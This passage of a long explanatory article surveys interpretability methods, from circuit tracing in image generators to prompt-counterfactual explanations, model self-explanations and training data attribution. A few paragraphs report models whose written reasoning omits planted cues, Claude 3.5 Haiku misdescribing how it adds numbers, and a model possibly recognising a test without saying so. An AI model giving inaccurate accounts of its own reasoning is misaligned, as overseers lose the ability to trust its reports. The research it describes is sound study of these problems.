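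More faithful explanations gave better guarantees at the same proof length. Some proofs treat attention as depending on size alone, and they gave stronger guarantees for models where this was closer to true. The relationship was loose, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case. The guarantee also depends on the proof writer's skill. Without one algebraic trick for adding up terms, the third proof is about as long but guarantees only 34.9%.

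Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this method for testing any explanation of a mechanism, since the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the proof's length measures its simplicity. People can calculate both numbers, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. (Jaburi contributed the text of one of the original proofs.) So far, though, the evidence comes from a toy task and from transformers without MLP layers, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs gave them no new kind of insight into the models.

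The guarantees are weak because of small irregularities in the network, not because of Suzuki and Wang's theorem. A tiny program can find the largest of four numbers, so the environment is simple and the theorem sets no significant minimum. Three of the tables of weights that determine attention are each close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced each table with its pattern and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly don't build up, but Gross and colleagues know of no short explanation for this and suspect that often none exists. An image generator has many layers and runs them again at every step, so worst-case errors would have far more chances to build up.

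## How much of a generated image can be traced inside the network?

Explaining why one picture has a boat requires tracing only the run that produced it, whereas a proof about the network has to allow for the worst case. Researchers first tried to trace such runs by looking at which words an image generator attends to. Newer methods break the network's activity into features and calculate how much each feature adds to later ones.

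### Attention maps

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the image through cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, such a layer gives every word a weight, and the position takes in information from the words in proportion to these weights. As *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) sets out, the weight on a word is proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

Here q and k are lists of d numbers, with q computed from the image at that position and k computed from the word. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The weights at each position add up to 1.

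Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, used these weights as explanations. Their method, DAAM, enlarges a word's weights to the size of the picture and combines them over layers, attention heads and denoising steps to produce one heat map per word. DAAM treats all heads alike, whereas *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) scores them by how strongly they respond to a given concept. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate, so a user can follow a word's weights from step to step.

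Tang and colleagues checked whether the map for a noun outlines the right object, and asked people to rate maps for other kinds of word. Both checks compare the map with what people see in the picture, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. A large weight means that a position takes in a lot of information from a word, but later layers may not use it. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so the numbers stored for "lake" may carry information about the horse. An object that the prompt doesn't mention, such as an unrequested boat, has no word to draw a map for.

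Other tools analyze individual denoising steps. Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, hide random parts of the noisy image and measure how much the denoiser's output changes. They report that the model first works on regions that carry meaning, such as an object's head, and fills in fine detail later. They also concentrated the denoising steps at the beginning or the end of a run. With the prompt "a doctor singing a song", the doctor's gender was settled when most steps came early, but not when most came late. Unlike reading an attention map, hiding part of the image is an intervention. It shows where and when something in the image matters, but not which of the network's intermediate results a generated object depends on.

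### Shares that add up

One way to be more precise is to divide an output into shares, one for each cause. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, does this for the inputs of a network. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to compare with the actual input x. For an output F, the share of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average slope of F with respect to xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x)

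The slope is how fast F changes when only xᵢ changes. Multiplying each slope by the distance moved and adding the results gives the whole change in F, so the shares always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called additive completeness. It has little to do with completeness under knockouts, as the AND and the OR show.

Suppose two inputs, a and b, rise together from 0 to 1. For values in between, we can write the AND as ab and the OR as a + b − ab. When both inputs equal t, the slope with respect to a is t for the AND and 1 − t for the OR. Both slopes average ½ along the line, and the same is true for b by symmetry, so each input receives half of the output in both cases. But setting a back to 0 changes the AND's output to 0 and leaves the OR's at 1. So even when the shares add up to the total, we can't infer from them what would happen without one of the inputs.

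### Circuit tracing in language models

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic divide up a language model's internal activity in a similar way. The MLP layers are the main obstacle, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train transcoders, which are substitutes for MLP layers that give nearly the same output through a few active features. People can label these features more easily than neurons. When transcoders replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model, the model chose the same next token as before on about half of the test prompts.

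That isn't good enough for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust the substitute model for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original, and they freeze the attention weights and a scaling factor in each layer at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

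For example, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph has two main routes. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely. The other starts from the name and makes "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the answer but much less effect on the other group of features, as expected of parallel routes.

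The exact match with the original output is no evidence that a graph is right, because transcoders that had learned nothing would match too, with everything in the error terms. Researchers therefore grade graphs with two scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a plan to use both on graphs of how a model recalls state capitals. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features, rather than from error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged so that influential nodes count for more. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and the feature gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The completeness score is higher because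 it counts the step from the feature to the output as explained, even though only half of the feature's own input is.

Graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, but hundreds of nodes remain.

### Tracing one feature of an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted circuit tracing to image generators. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], makes a picture in four denoising steps. In its first 19 blocks, the prompt and the image have separate streams of activity, which exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, and usually no more than a few hundred are active at any one position.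 Some features respond to recognisable things, such as bicycles, cat eyes, shadows or reflections in water.

Each graph starts from a target, which is one feature in one layer, at one position and one step. Let h be the total input that determines how active the target is. With attention and scaling frozen,

h = b + ΣA

The constant b is the sum of the terms that don't come from any source in the graph. Each A is the contribution of one source, which may be an earlier feature in either stream, the noisy image, the prompt or a transcoder's error. For a feature, A is its activity multiplied by a weight that measures how strongly the feature raises or lowers the target. If b is 2, two features contribute 7 and −3, the noisy image contributes 1 and the errors contribute 3, then h is 10 and the contributions add up to 8. In a frozen network the slopes are constant, so integrated gradients with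 a baseline of zero would give the same contributions.

The sum is exact only while every source stays in the graph. Each source has sources of its own, and tracing them all would take far too long. Mazur and colleagues stop after following 1,000 features, which takes about 40 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and lump the features they haven't followed into further error terms. They then merge copies of the same feature at different positions and prune the least influential features and connections. For a target in the image stream, this takes the median graph from 10,356 nodes to 310, with some 16,000 connections. The table gives the average make-up of h − b in 86 pruned graphs:

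| Source | Targets in the text stream | Targets in the image stream |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84% | 46% |
| Error terms | 4% | 30% |
| Prompt and noisy image, directly | 6% | 12% |
| Contributions too small to record | 1% | 8% |
| Removed by pruning | 6% | 4% |

For the image stream, only 46% of the quantity is traced to features that somebody could try to label. That figure is a net share, because contributions can be positive or negative. In the example above, the two features contribute 7 and −3, so they make up 4 of the 8, or 50%. Features contributing 70 and −66 would also give 50%, but a small mistake about either one would matter far more. Some of the 30% could become readable with a larger budget, since it includes features that the researchers didn't follow.

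### When the prompt matters

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 targets in the image stream at each of the four steps and added up the absolute contributions from each stream. The text stream's average share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 28.6%, 11.1% and 5.4% at the next three. If the prompt mainly affects the image early, then interfering with it late should have little effect. To test this, they suppressed a group of text features for "cat" in 36 pictures, made from 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppression during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but suppression during the last two steps removed it from none. The people who labelled the pictures didn't know which treatment each one had received.

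The pattern fits earlier work that Mazur and colleagues cite, and it partly holds in other models. In FLUX.1[dev], a 50-step model related to the first, the text share fell from 77.9% to 6.1% between matching noise levels. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell only from 91.5% to 36.1%.

A text share of 5.4% at the last step measures the prompt's direct effect at that step, not its effect on the whole picture. The noisy image already contains a cat by then, largely because of the prompt. The graph for that step treats the noisy image as given and doesn't trace it back to earlier steps. It may correctly show that the cat's eyes depend on what is already in the image, but finding out how the cat got there requires the graph for an earlier step.

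"Suppressing" understates the intervention, which multiplied the features' activity by −30, whereas an ordinary knockout would have multiplied it by zero. Reversing a signal and making it 30 times as strong puts the network in a state it never normally reaches. The result therefore shows that changing these features this way can remove a cat early in the run, but it is weaker evidence of how much the cat depended on them at their normal strength. The comparison between early and late steps is fairer because the multiplier was the same in both.

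Information can also be present in the text stream without affecting the picture. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", the model tends to draw a cat anyway, even though text features for emptiness are active. On 80 such pictures, boosting those features raised the share without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat every time. The word "without" was encoded but had little effect, which is the problem behind the objection to attention maps.

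### The white stop sign

FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph for a feature that responds to red regions, features active on the words "stop sign" increase its activation and features for "white" decrease it. The increase is often larger, which may explain the error. If this explanation is right, suppressing the red feature together with the "stop sign" features that feed it should correct the color better than suppressing the red feature alone.

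It did, but suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one whichever four they are. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran a comparison with a fixed budget of four, always including the red feature, and chose the other three in different ways. They used eight prompts for objects in unusual colours, with 30 seeds each, and one person labelled the results:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
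|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that set the prompt apart from a neutral one | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus the three most often active along with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The method that comes closest to the graph picks features that tend to be active at the same time as the red one, without any tracing. Features chosen with the graph produced the right colour more often, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference isn't statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, 13.8% against 21.7%, but when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. On a blue strawberry, the features chosen with the graph destroyed the object for all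 30 random seeds.

On this model, then, the experiment supports the account of the stop sign but doesn't show that a graph was needed to find it. The graph has a clearer advantage on the other two models. Among pictures that started out red, choices based on the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% on FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for the rival, and in 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41.4%. They also destroyed fewer objects on both models. All these results rely on labels from the vision-language model, which can differ a lot from people's. In another experiment, on baseball bats, human labellers found the predicted effect of one intervention in 87.5% of pictures, compared with 37.5% according to the vision-language model's labels.

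### How faithful are the graphs?

The most direct evidence comes from removing features from the original FLUX.1[schnell] at their normal strength. For each of the 86 graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed the 30 most influential features one at a time, measured how much each of the others changed, and compared the size of these changes with the influence the graph predicted. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is exactly right and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues got 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

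So the graphs show fairly well which features matter more, but only roughly how much more. Pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ tenfold in their real effects. The test also did not distinguish positive effects from negative ones, and the graphs came from case studies the researchers picked because they looked promising.

A test of one reflection feature was more specific. In its graph, the largest source by far was a similar feature one layer earlier. Suppressing that earlier feature removed or weakened reflections in 44 of 85 pictures, and in 38 of those it left the water or mirror intact. As a control, similar to the random circuits for GPT-2, two features from the same layer with about 1% of the earlier feature's contribution were suppressed equally hard, which made no visible difference to any picture. But by the vision-language model's count, suppressing the earlier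 feature removed or faded the reflection in only 16 pictures.

Mazur and colleagues didn't run only the parts in a graph, which is how Wang and colleagues tested the name-task circuit. The closest result comes from a model with all 32 transcoders in place and no error terms. Its images keep the original layout but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### How complete?

By the additive standard, a graph is complete as long as it keeps every source, because the error terms make up any difference. As with the full description, achieving this requires no understanding of the network. The graphs that Mazur and colleagues built don't meet the standard even before pruning, because they leave out the smallest contributions. Their sums were off by an average of 8% for image targets and 5% for text targets, counting errors in either direction. The 46% figure is more informative, but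 it applies only to the input to one feature. The graphs cover 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so they don't explain what happens in the other 41 between an active feature and the finished picture.

Mazur and colleagues haven't tested completeness under knockouts, but one of their experiments suggests that combinations of features matter. On prompts for a dog, suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but put a cat in only one. Reversing a feature that normally inhibits cat features never produced a cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The switch seems to depend on both changes together, although their strengths also differed between the conditions.

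Freezing attention leaves another gap. A graph can show that the region around the boat took in information from the word "lake", but not why it attended to that word. The same gap appears in language models. When Ameisen and colleagues asked one for an acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to contribute almost nothing. They suspect the word mainly affected where the model attended.

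### How minimal?

A graph of 310 nodes is small compared with the network, but it isn't minimal in any of the senses defined earlier, because the pruning keeps features with high influence without testing whether they are necessary for the target. It is also too large for a person to take in. Mazur and colleagues looked at 50 to 100 nodes in each graph, grouped those that seemed to belong together, and produced accounts as short as the one about the stop sign. A person would call that account the explanation, and the evidence for it comes from the interventions, since the sums would be the same whatever labels the features had.

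Tracing a whole picture this way is impractical. Even in the least active image layer, about 82 features are active at each of 1,024 positions, so tracing them all at a single step would take one graphics processor over six years. A question about one object needs far fewer graphs. In the closest example, the prompt was "a red apple and a blue cup", and the concern was that red might leak onto the cup. With three of five seeds, the graph for blue contained some weak red features, and boosting them turned the cup red. With the other two seeds, the graph contained no such features, and boosting red features coloured the background instead. The graphs had captured a difference between individual pictures, although five pictures is a very small sample.

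The same approach might work for the boat. A graph measures each contribution relative to an inactive source, but we want to know why the image shows a boat rather than open water. We could trace the same boat feature in two runs with the same prompt, one that produced a boat and one that didn't, and compare the contributions. Some would differ because a source was more active in one run. Others would differ because attention shifted elsewhere, and the graphs don't explain those differences.

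## Can the prompt, or the model's own account, explain an output?

Tracing features requires the model's weights and a powerful graphics processor, and most people who wonder about the boat have neither. Two other methods don't require looking inside the network. Anyone can change the prompt and see whether the boat goes away, and if the model writes text, they can also ask it why it answered as it did.

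### Masking words in the prompt

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) hide some of the words in a prompt and look at how the output changes, much as ablation tests a network by disabling parts of it.

Generative models complicate this in two ways. The output is a whole text, which nearly always changes somehow, so the user has to say which change matters. It also varies between runs, so it may change even if the prompt doesn't. The procedure therefore uses a classifier, a program that judges whether an output has a certain characteristic, and scores many outputs together:

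1. Generate several outputs from the prompt, usually 10. Run the classifier on each and combine the results into one score, such as the share of outputs with the characteristic. The user chooses a threshold for the score.
2. Replace one word with underscores, generate 10 more outputs and score them. Do this for every word. A word is an explanation by itself if masking it takes the score below the threshold.
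3. Mask the remaining words in pairs, then in threes, and so on, trying first the words that lowered the score most. When a set works, skip every larger set that contains it.
4. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

For example, Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive. The average sentiment score was below zero, the neutral point, and it rose above zero when "horrible" was removed. The explanation is therefore that the stories would have been positive on average without "horrible" in the prompt. Some stories were still very negative, and a user who wanted those to be rare would have got a different explanation or none. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of score and threshold, much as it depends on the choice of foil.

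"Smallest" has a particular meaning here. Suppose that an image generator gets the prompt "a fishing lake near a harbour", and that these (invented) numbers of pictures contain a boat:

| Words masked | Pictures with a boat, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| near | 8 |
| lake | 7 |
| harbour | 6 |
| fishing | 4 |
| lake, harbour | 2 |

With a threshold of 5, there are two explanations: "fishing", and "lake" and "harbour" together. "Lake" and "harbour" must both be removed because either word is enough to keep most of the boats. This second explanation is longer but still minimal, because Goethals and colleagues require only that no smaller set inside an explanation is also an explanation. Hadad and colleagues' subset-minimal circuits meet the same condition, except that a circuit is a set of parts to keep and an explanation here is a set of words to remove. A prompt can have many such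 sets for the same reason that a network can have many circuits.

One real example had too many explanations. Goethals and colleagues asked two language models to continue news headlines, and a classifier judged the politics of each story. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", the small model OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in 8 out of 10 runs. Masking any one of "Trump", "Democrat" or "accusation" reduced this to none, and masking "to" reduced it to one.

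Goethals and colleagues call their explanations correct because masking the words changes the output. In that sense "to" is a correct explanation, but it looks a lot like the Donkey Kong transistor. Masking it leaves an underscore in the middle of the headline, and the slant may depend more on the headline being intact than on the word "to". They didn't compare each explanation with a harmless change at the same place, which would have helped to separate these possibilities. Ten runs is also a small sample. A masked prompt that really gives right-leaning stories 60% of the time will score below 5 out of 10 about once in six tries, and the search tries many sets, so some could pass by chance.

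They did check whether the words matter in other prompts. They took the 20 words that turned up most often in explanations, relative to how common they were, and found 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories for these headlines leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%, which is good evidence that the words matter as a group. A similar check on negative stories gave weaker evidence. Rephrasing the sentences identified in the explanations lowered the negativity score from 0.39 to 0.28, but rephrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31.

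Goethals and colleagues tested only language models and leave images to future work. An advantage of image generators is that a user who keeps the seed fixed can edit the prompt without changing the noise. This explains why one picture has a boat, whereas averaging over seeds explains why the prompt tends to produce boats. A word might raise the share of pictures with boats from 60% to 80% but make no difference to that one picture. Either approach can require too many pictures. A prompt of 50 words has 1,225 pairs of words, so testing every pair with 10 seeds takes 12,250 pictures.

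### Explanations that help with prediction

Identifying the word "horrible" is useful because it helps us predict what the model would do without it. Some researchers judge every explanation, whatever its source, by this standard, called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation is good if it helps somebody predict what the model does on altered inputs.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A predictor P, such as a person or another language model, sees an input x, the model's answer y and an altered input x′, and guesses how the model will answer x′. Then P guesses again after reading the explanation e:

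first guess = P(x, y, x′)

second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation gets credit only if it makes the predictor P's guesses more accurate. P has to guess what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. P's instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a warning that the model makes mistakes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but an accurate report of it from the model would be an excellent explanation, because a reader could predict that the model will refuse a history question about the atomic bomb and answer a dangerous question that avoids the word.

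The standard has two weaknesses. First, it depends on who is predicting, so a true explanation gets no credit if the predictor would have guessed right without it. Second, it tests only behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) mentions the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, but that can only mean behavioural faithfulness, which even the wrong account of the AC program had.

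### Behaviours that nobody planted

In many tests of explanations, researchers plant a cause in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, so they know what a good explanation should mention. *Would this change your answer?* instead uses a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to look for odd behaviour in ordinary use.

CHIVE gives a language model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour in a single response. It then runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a language model judge reads the experiments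 and scores how well they support the proposed explanation. CHIVE keeps explanations that score at least 8 out of 10.

One investigation began when Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, described a short function, randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma usually wrote that it returns values from 2 to 9. CHIVE renamed the two parameters and left the arithmetic alone:

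| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

The error depends on the names, and mostly on the two appearing together, almost like a logical AND. Other experiments ruled out rival explanations. The error was just as common when the function appeared without the surrounding script, and a comment explaining what the parameters do only reduced the error rate to 73%.

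The CHIVE study doesn't report what share of its explanations are right. The researchers expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they don't treat any as established. To check the claims about individual edits, a separate agent read a description of each edit, such as "rename the parameters", made the edit afresh and measured the result. A filter had already removed between a third and two-thirds of the claims, mainly because the proposed cause was too vague, and about 90% of the rest held up. So a specific claim that an edit does or doesn't matter is usually reliable, but an explanation that connects several such claims is less certain.

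The researchers then tested whether looking inside the network improves prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 read Gemma's responses and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. It scored 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every edit that matters above every edit that doesn't. When it could also use tools that describe the network's activity, including a sparse autoencoder, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for the tool the researchers examined most closely, an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

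This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain an output by listing the active features. It has less bearing on attribution graphs like those of Mazur and colleagues, because the predictor wasn't allowed to suppress features, which would have come too close to running the experiment.

### Asking the model

Researchers can ask a language model for the counterfactual directly. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. Each model then edited the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and classified the edited version. They measured faithfulness as the share of edits that did change the answer. This share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

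In one version of the experiment, the models first named the evidence behind their original answer and then edited that evidence. This guidance made the edits smaller and a closer match to the words that people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the guided edits reflect the structure of the request more than what drives the model's decision. That seems likely, although smaller edits are also less likely to change an answer, so size alone may explain part of the drop. Either way, a reader judging by plausibility and brevity would prefer the guided explanations, even though they explain the model less well.

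A model may also say it rejected an option because information was missing, and researchers can test that reason by supplying the information. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to pick an answer from several candidates, each with a short profile, and to say which one they had ruled out and why. In one case the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It kept its original answer when the added sentence was about a Chilean football season, and when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

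In that case the stated reason had some effect on the choice. Over many cases the results are mixed. In the main comparison, with three models and about 380 questions, adding the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. In the rest, the two sentences had the same result. With a second set of models the split was 10 to 6, which could easily be chance. The clearest result came when there were six candidates. An irrelevant sentence was then more likely to draw the model to a candidate if the model had named that candidate as rejected (36 cases against 9), an effect that had nothing to do with the sentence's content. Even without any edits there was reason to doubt the stated reasons, because about 32% of the specific complaints about missing facts were about facts that the profile did contain.

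Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. The relevant sentences also fitted their profiles more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and in the main comparison the effect was weaker among the pairs whose sentences were closest in fit. Small measurement errors matter too. An early version of the program that read the answers sometimes recorded the rejected candidate as the chosen one, and would have given six significant results instead of four.

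Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like an explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it can't serve as one without further checks. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but CHIVE found a similar case without planting anything. Asked to pick two shows from a list, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Written reasoning is a better explanation when the model needs it to reach the answer, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability*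 (2026) summarises. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that deleting a single step changed the answer less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, but 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks in o4-mini, a model trained to reason.

There is little evidence that a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. CHIVE trained a model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same examples to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model had no advantage in predicting itself, though other researchers have found one in a narrower test. This matters for pictures because a diffusion model writes nothing about itself. If a chatbot uses one to draw a lake and the user asks why the picture includes a boat, the reply comes from a language model that didn't draw it. The reply may still be a good guess, and the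 user can test it by editing the prompt.

### Is dependence all that a user needs?

Experiments on prompts can show that an output depends on something in the input. On Woodward's account that is an explanation, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the input to the output. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. An attribution graph showed that it combines ordinary addition with something like a look-up table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, which gives the right total but isn't the method it used.

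A user who wants a lake without a boat needs to know which word of the prompt to change, and has no practical use for the rest of the explanation. For example, replacing 20 words made OLMo's stories less slanted, and nobody had to know how OLMo works.

Edits to the prompt are a less reliable guide to how the model will behave on untested prompts, because two mechanisms can agree on every tested prompt and differ on the next one. We know that renaming two parameters fixes Gemma's description of one function, but not whether Gemma misreads every function with suggestive names. Unless we know the mechanism, each new case needs another experiment. Some causes are also hard to edit. *Would this change your answer?* gives the example of a model that may have behaved as it did because it recognised a test without saying so. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt would probably change the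 task as well.

Goethals and colleagues note that their method can't explain a model's default behaviour. If an image generator puts a boat on nearly every stretch of water, however the user words the request, the search won't find an edit that removes the boat. The reason for the boat must then lie in the model's weights and the pictures used to train it, rather than in the prompt.

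## Can the training data explain an output?

An image generator may draw boats on lakes because most of the lakes in its training photographs had boats. But Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that when a model has learned from enough pictures, its output often stays almost the same whichever single picture or artist is left out of the training data. Semafor, in *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026), took this to mean that most such images "can't be traced back to the data they were trained on". That claim is broader than the study's and doesn't follow from its results.

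### The question and its cost

Would this picture have been different if a certain photograph had been absent from training? To find out, one could delete the photograph, train a new model from scratch on the rest, and run it with the same prompt, settings and seed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write the answer as

Δᵢ = V(x; θ₋ᵢ) − V(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the original model's weights and θ₋ᵢ for the weights after retraining without image i. V is a score for how the model behaves on the picture x. It could be an object detector's score for the boat in the picture that each model makes from the same prompt and seed. To measure an artist's influence, one removes all of that artist's works before retraining.

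Retraining also introduces other differences, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. In one experiment in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, a preprint of the same research, Dai and Gifford (2024) dealt with this by giving every model the same starting weights and image order, and replacing the deleted image with a black one.

The main obstacle is computing time. For a training set of 162,770 images, deleting each image in turn and retraining requires 162,771 training runs, including one for the original model. The preprint estimates that this would take years or even centuries.

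### Estimating the answer

Most researchers therefore estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. The usual estimate, called an influence function, is

influence of image i = g_V · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

gᵢ is the slope of the training error on image i with respect to each weight. H describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained weights, and H⁻¹gᵢ estimates how far the weights would move if image i were removed from the training data. Multiplying this estimate by g_V, the slope of the score V, converts it into a change in the score.

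Suppose a model has one weight, its output is that weight, and its training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The weight with the smallest total squared error is their average, 5. At that weight, the slope of the squared error on 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the total error has a curvature of 6, with each number contributing 2. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives an estimated change of −8/6 from deleting 9, which would move the output to about 3.67. The actual output would be 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimated change is too small because the curvature of 6 still includes the deleted number, and using the remaining curvature of 4 would give exactly 3.

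This error hardly matters in a large training set. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tried such a correction on an image generator in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, and it changed their method's accuracy by about 0.3%. Other shortcuts matter more. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Many methods also estimate the change in the training error, although a model's error on a picture can change without the picture changing much. Liu and colleagues instead estimate how much the denoiser's output would change on noisy versions of the picture. Using the training error instead made their method 9.3% less accurate.

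Another approach makes a model unlearn the generated picture. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, copy the model and train the copy further on ordinary training images while pushing up its error on the generated picture. They check which training images the copy has become worse at denoising. This takes one short training run for each generated picture, with no separate runs for the training images. The method assumes that influence works both ways, so that unlearning the picture most harms the copy's ability to denoise the images that helped to produce it. Serrà and colleagues accept that this doesn't establish a causal relation, but cite earlier experiments in which influence in the two directions was correlated.

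### Removing a source exactly

Dai and Gifford built a generator from which they could remove any source completely, so that they did not have to estimate the effect of removing it. The generator is an ensemble of separately trained denoisers whose outputs are averaged at every step. Each denoiser is trained on a different part of the training data. To remove a source, they switch off every denoiser that was trained on it and run the rest with the same noise.

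The ensemble must be trained so that one source can be removed without losing others. With four members, this can be done by training a different pair on each source, which allows up to six sources because there are six pairs. Switching off members 1 and 2 then removes only the source assigned to that pair, because every other source was used to train member 3, member 4 or both. Most of the preprint's ensembles had 22 members, each trained on about half of the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, which is more than enough to assign each source in any of the datasets to a different group.

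For each generated picture y, they made a new version yᵢ without each source i in turn. Their measure of attributability is the counterfactual radius, the largest change that any single removal produced:

radius of y = the largest distance between y and any yᵢ

They measured distance mainly by comparing pixels and by using OpenCLIP, a neural network, to compare what the pictures show. The published study has 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothes, small photographs, faces and art. In 16 of the ensembles, a source was a single image. In six it was all the photographs of one person, and in two it was all the works of one artist.

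The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The power law fitted the pixel distances fairly well (R² = 0.85) and the OpenCLIP distances less well (R² = 0.59). The radius shrank for images, people and artists, and for models that take text prompts.

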